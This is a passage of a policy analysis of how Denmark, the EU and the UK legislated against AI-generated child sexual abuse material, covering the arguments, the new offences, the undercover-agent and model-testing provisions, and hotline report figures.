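Police tend to stress that AI-generated images divert investigators from real children. The number of images makes this plausible. The BBC cited 2024 research in which the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes CSAM, counted 3,512 AI-generated images on a single dark web site in one month. The two concurring judges in the Anderegg case also noted that offenders may disguise pictures of real abuse as computer-generated ones. The argument about diversion is more persuasive than the claim about normalisation because it does not depend on disputed claims about psychology. Police and child protection groups have described the burden, but their statements do not measure how many hours investigators lose or how many children they find later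 than they otherwise would.

A ban would solve only part of that problem. If synthetic and real images are equally illegal, prosecutors can obtain a conviction without proving that the child exists. Investigators still have to find out whether the child is real, because a real child may need help. A ban would save them work only if it reduced the number of synthetic images in circulation.

The claim that AI-generated material has no victim could be undermined if the model was trained on real abuse images. The concurring judges cited a 2026 law review article reporting that a major dataset for image generators had contained hundreds of CSAM images. They suggested that a market for AI-generated material might increase demand for real abuse images to train models on. The presence of such images in one dataset is much better established than any effect on demand, and the judges said that the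 record in their case was too thin to assess the issue. The argument is also a poor basis for a general ban because it applies only to models trained on abuse material. Prosecutors in the Randers case could not prove that the seller's models had been trained on it.

Defenders of synthetic material sometimes argue that it protects children by replacing real images, which assumes that people make abuse images mainly to supply a market. Someone who abuses a child and records it for other purposes has no reason to stop because generated images are cheap. The US Supreme Court used a version of this argument in 2002, when it rejected the government's claim that banning virtual images would help eliminate the market for real ones. The Court reasoned that if the two were interchangeable, few producers would risk prosecution by abusing children when fictional images would do.

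None of the research the appeals court listed tested whether synthetic images replace real ones, and the Danish district court found no evidence for the idea when the seller raised it. The devices police seized in Operation Cumberland might provide evidence, since they could show whether people who paid for generated images also collected real ones. But a customer who had both might have been moving from real material to synthetic or the other way round, so investigators would need to know when he acquired each.

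## How lawmakers responded

Denmark, the European Union and the United Kingdom were each preparing new criminal law on AI-generated CSAM when police made most of the arrests of the Danish seller's customers on 26 February 2025. The European Commission had proposed a new directive in February 2024, and the Council of the EU (2024), which represents the member governments, had its own version by the end of that year. The Danish justice ministry sent out a draft bill on 10 February 2025, and the British government introduced its bill on 25 February.

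The operation therefore prompted none of the three. It may have made them easier to pass, but the politicians who led the work in Copenhagen and Brussels based their arguments on other evidence.

### Denmark: realistic as a whole

The Danish draft, Justitsministeriet's *Forslag til Lov om ændring af straffeloven, retsplejeloven og lov om Offerfonden* (2025), worded the offences the same way as the bill parliament later received as L 184. The draft's file number dates from 2024, so the ministry had probably started work before the district court convicted the seller in January 2025. Presenting the bill on 28 March in *Skriftlig fremsættelse* (2025), justice minister Hummelgaard credited three of its proposals to the charity Save the Children Denmark (Red Barnet) and did not mention the operation.

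Save the Children Denmark runs a hotline where people can anonymously report links to suspected CSAM. According to the Danish Ministry of Justice, the charity complained that most of the computer-generated material it saw was not lifelike enough for section 235. It also complained that police were reluctant to pursue plainly computer-generated material, even when it was otherwise lifelike, so the hotline did not pass much of it on. The first complaint concerns a gap in the law, while the second is partly about police priorities, which a new definition can influence but not determine.

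L 184 replaced the requirement of near-photographic likeness with a test of overall realism. An image is now covered if it gives the impression of actually depicting a person under 18, even if it is clearly computer-generated. Courts can consider how detailed the skin, hair, eyes or fingers are.

An image might meet every other requirement of section 235 and show a fictitious person who appears to be under 18, with skin and hair that look photographic but a visible error in one hand that reveals it is not a photograph. Under the old test, the defence could argue that the error meant the image lacked "full likeness" to a photograph, the phrase in the 2003 explanatory notes. The prosecution could answer that the same notes also accepted an approximate likeness. The outcome was uncertain, which gave police a reason not to pursue the case. Under the new test, a conviction is likely because the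 hand is only one detail in an otherwise realistic picture.

| Version of the image | Old test | New test, from 1 July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Looks like a photograph | Covered | Covered |
| Lifelike, with a visible error | Doubtful | Covered if realistic as a whole |
| Lifelike, with a cartoon filter or an added fantasy feature | Probably not covered | May be covered |
| Drawing or animated cartoon | Not covered | Not covered |

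Parliament added "or material which must be equated with it" to section 235, but the ministry tied those words mainly to sexualised posing pictures without nudity. The new realism test appears in the explanatory notes rather than the section itself. There, the ministry reinterpreted the existing phrase "other visual depictions", a method the seller's lawyer had objected to in the Randers case. The Supreme Court ruled against the seller, which makes the objection harder to win. But his images looked like photographs, so a defendant with a visibly artificial image could still argue that the statute gave him no warning.

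L 184 also extended section 226 to generated images. The section sets a prison term of up to six years for recording sexual material of someone under 18 in order to sell or distribute it. It had applied only to recordings of real people, so prosecutors could charge someone who generated images with possessing or distributing them, but not with this more serious production offence. Police can now bring the charge before the producer has sold anything, provided they can prove that he meant to.

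The amendment left the penalties in section 235 unchanged, so a Danish customer of the seller's platform would have faced the same maximum before and after it. Distribution carries up to two years in prison, or six in particularly aggravating circumstances. Possessing the material, or viewing it online or for payment, carries up to one year.

### Objections to the Danish bill

The ministry's consultation on the draft ran until 10 March 2025 and was still open when Europol announced the arrests. The most detailed criticism of the new test, summarised in Justitsministeriet's *Høringsnotat om forslag til lov om ændring af straffeloven* (2025), came from Sidsel Harder, a sociologist at the University of Copenhagen. She found it unclear how a court should decide whether a generated image seems to depict a person under 18. Age is hard to judge even in photographs, and a generated body does not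 have to follow real anatomy. She also asked how many unrealistic features an image could have, and when a detailed picture becomes a drawing if it no longer has to be mistaken for a photograph.

The ministry replied that it is enough for the person to appear younger than 18. On realism, it repeated its examples, said a more precise definition was not possible, and left the boundary to be settled in practice, without changing the bill. Its position is understandable, because producers could use a list of permitted flaws to choose which one to add. But the first defendants in borderline cases will have to find out in court whether their images are covered.

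The bill's provision on undercover agents drew stronger opposition. Danish police had been able to use undercover agents in online CSAM cases since 2020, but the agents could not share CSAM, even when a suspect demanded it before he would talk to them. L 184 lets them share artificial material. The Danish Bar and Law Society objected that police would add to the amount of illegal material online and could not stop others from passing it on, including in other countries.

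The Danish Data Ethics Council supported the power because it expected police to add little material compared with what already circulates. It recommended that police use only AI tools that had not been trained on real abuse material, report on their use every year, and have the scheme evaluated after about two years. Police may find the first recommendation hard to follow if they use somebody else's model, because its training data could be as hard to trace as it was for prosecutors in the Randers case.

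According to Folketinget (2025), two small parties proposed removing the power from the bill. They failed, and the power remains in the final act, Justitsministeriet's *Lov om ændring af straffeloven, retsplejeloven og lov om Offerfonden* (2025). The act took effect on 1 July 2025 but does not apply in Greenland or the Faroe Islands.

Section 235 of Denmark's Criminal Code had covered photograph-like images of fictitious children since 2003, so some AI-generated CSAM was already illegal before the act. The act extended the ban to less realistic images.

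### The European Union: possession and tools

The new EU directive is a "recast", a revised text that replaces the 2011 directive. Agence Europe's *Reform of CSAM directive takes shape at end of third interinstitutional negotiations* reported that the Commission wanted broader definitions so that lawmakers would not have to revise the rules after every technological advance. The Council's proposals of February 2026 took the same approach.

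The European Parliament was more explicit about AI. In June 2025 it voted 599 to 2, with 62 abstentions, for a position that covered realistic images of a child "regardless of the method of creation or manipulation" and named AI and deepfakes as examples. According to the European Parliament's *Combating the sexual abuse and sexual exploitation of children* (2025), members wanted maximum sentences of at least two years for acquiring or possessing CSAM for private use and at least four for distributing it, double the figures in the 2011 directive.

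Council and Parliament negotiators reached a provisional deal on 22 June 2026. The Internet Watch Foundation's *IWF welcomes political agreement on recast of EU Directive on child sexual abuse* (2026) listed possession of AI-generated CSAM among the new offences. The new offence should end or narrow the option in the 2011 directive to exempt people who make realistic images and keep them for private use. The effect depends on the article's wording, because a general ban on possession can still have exceptions.

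The deal also covers the supply of AI tools, which was not a separate offence under the 2011 directive. Member states will have to punish anyone who designs, adapts or distributes AI systems for producing CSAM, according to the Council in The Brussels Times' *EU confronts abuse with AI-focused law updates, extended justice timelines*. Prosecutors would no longer have to link the supplier to a particular customer's crime. The European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026) confirmed higher maximum penalties for several offences, but the final figures may differ from those in Parliament's 2025 negotiating position.

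An offence aimed at tools could also catch developers of ordinary image generators, which people can misuse. Lenaers (2026), who led Parliament's work on the directive, wrote in *A turning point for protecting Europe's children online* that it targets "intent and design" and leaves general-purpose and open AI technology alone. Lenaers called this provision difficult to negotiate. The limit protects legitimate developers, but someone who adapts a model for abuse can describe it as a general tool for adult material, and prosecutors will need messages, training data or advertisements to show otherwise.

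ECLAG (2026), a coalition of child protection groups, welcomed the AI provisions but criticised other parts of the deal. It said that member states had been unwilling to commit to prevention, such as training for professionals and sex education, and that the deal did too little about the grooming of teenagers. The criticism about prevention also applies to AI-generated material, because a new offence does not help people who want support before they buy anything.

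Lenaers supported his case with figures from the Internet Watch Foundation and a visit to the charity. He did not mention Operation Cumberland. The tool offence would not cover most of the seller's known conduct, because the courts convicted him over images and did not find that he had supplied models.

The directive had probably not become law by early December 2026. Parliament's civil liberties committee was due to endorse the deal on 4 November, according to the EPP Group's *Justice for child sexual abuse victims must not expire* (2026). European Parliament Research's *Plenary round-up* (2026) lists no vote on it in its summary of the late November session. Member states will have three years after adoption to change their laws, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU deal on combating child sexual abuse* (2026), so the new offences may not apply in some countries until about 2029.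 Denmark has an opt-out and will not have to adopt them. The deal does not settle the separate dispute over whether companies may scan private messages for CSAM.

### The ban in the AI Act

The EU moved faster on companies that sell or run AI systems. In May 2026, negotiators agreed to amend the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, to ban systems that generate CSAM or sexual images of people without their consent. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026) reported that the ban applies to anyone who puts a system on the EU market to generate such material, or without reasonable safety measures to prevent it. Member states gave final approval on 29 June, according to MLex's *AI simplification package gets final approval from EU member states* (2026).

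The requirement for safety measures covers general-purpose systems, which the directive's tool offence leaves out. A company can breach the requirement through carelessness. The AI Act sets fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover for prohibited practices, while the directive requires prison sentences for individuals.

The ban would do little to stop someone who generates images at home with software they have already downloaded. The AI Act's duties for users do not cover personal, non-professional activity, and anyone who can modify a model may be able to remove its developer's safety measures. Police still need criminal laws against the images and the tools used to make them in such cases.

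### The United Kingdom: tools and testing

British law already covered realistic AI-generated images before 2025. Since 1994 it has treated an indecent "pseudo-photograph" of a child, an image that appears to be a photograph however it was made, much like a real one. The Crime and Policing Bill therefore targeted the software, proposing an offence of making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply an image generator made or adapted to create CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison.

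The British proposal covered possession of an AI tool for generating child sexual abuse material, whereas the published summaries of the EU deal mention only designing, adapting, distributing and supplying one. Under the British proposal, police who found such a tool on a suspect's computer could charge the suspect even if he had deleted every image or not yet made any. They would still have to prove that the tool was made or adapted for that purpose.

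Because the laws on images were strict, developers who tested whether a model would produce CSAM risked committing a crime if it did. In November 2025 the government proposed an amendment that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child protection organisations to run such tests. The children's charity NSPCC welcomed the proposal but said testing should be compulsory. The developer of a carelessly built model has little reason to volunteer for a test that might expose its flaws. The government promised to bring experts together to work out how to test safely, which addressed the risk of leaks and the welfare of testers but not the NSPCC's call for compulsory testing.

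### How much material the laws face

Save the Children Denmark received 4,069 reports of suspected AI-generated CSAM in the first half of 2026, according to B.T.'s *Anmeldelser om AI-genereret overgrebsmateriale af børn og unge stiger* (2026). Reports had more than doubled from 2,770 in 2024 to 6,558 in 2025. If the second half of 2026 matched the first, the year's total would be about 8,100, roughly a quarter more than in 2025.

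These are unconfirmed reports from members of the public who believe they have seen such material. Several people may report the same page, and a single page may hold thousands of images. The person shown may be an adult, the picture may be a drawing that Danish law allows, or a supposedly generated image may be a photograph of real abuse. Hotline staff assess each report before deciding whether to send it to the police.

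By mid-October the hotline had passed on 377 reports in 2026. That is about 9 per cent of the half-year total, but the 377 cover a longer period, so the true share would be closer to 6 per cent if reports kept arriving at the same rate. Staff may set aside duplicates or pages that have already disappeared, so the remaining reports were not necessarily false or about legal material. B.T. gave no equivalent figure for earlier years, so it is impossible to tell whether the new realism test has led the hotline to pass on more material.

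The Internet Watch Foundation recorded a 154 per cent rise in reports of realistic AI-generated imagery in 2025, and a more than 260-fold rise in AI-generated videos. The rise in videos was so steep partly because there were so few in 2024. The charity also said that the material is increasingly indistinguishable from genuine abuse. Before L 184, Save the Children Denmark had said that most of what it saw was not lifelike enough to be illegal. The two organisations see different material, but image generators also improved between the two statements. If image generators keep improving, more images would have been illegal under Denmark's old test, and fewer will need the new one.
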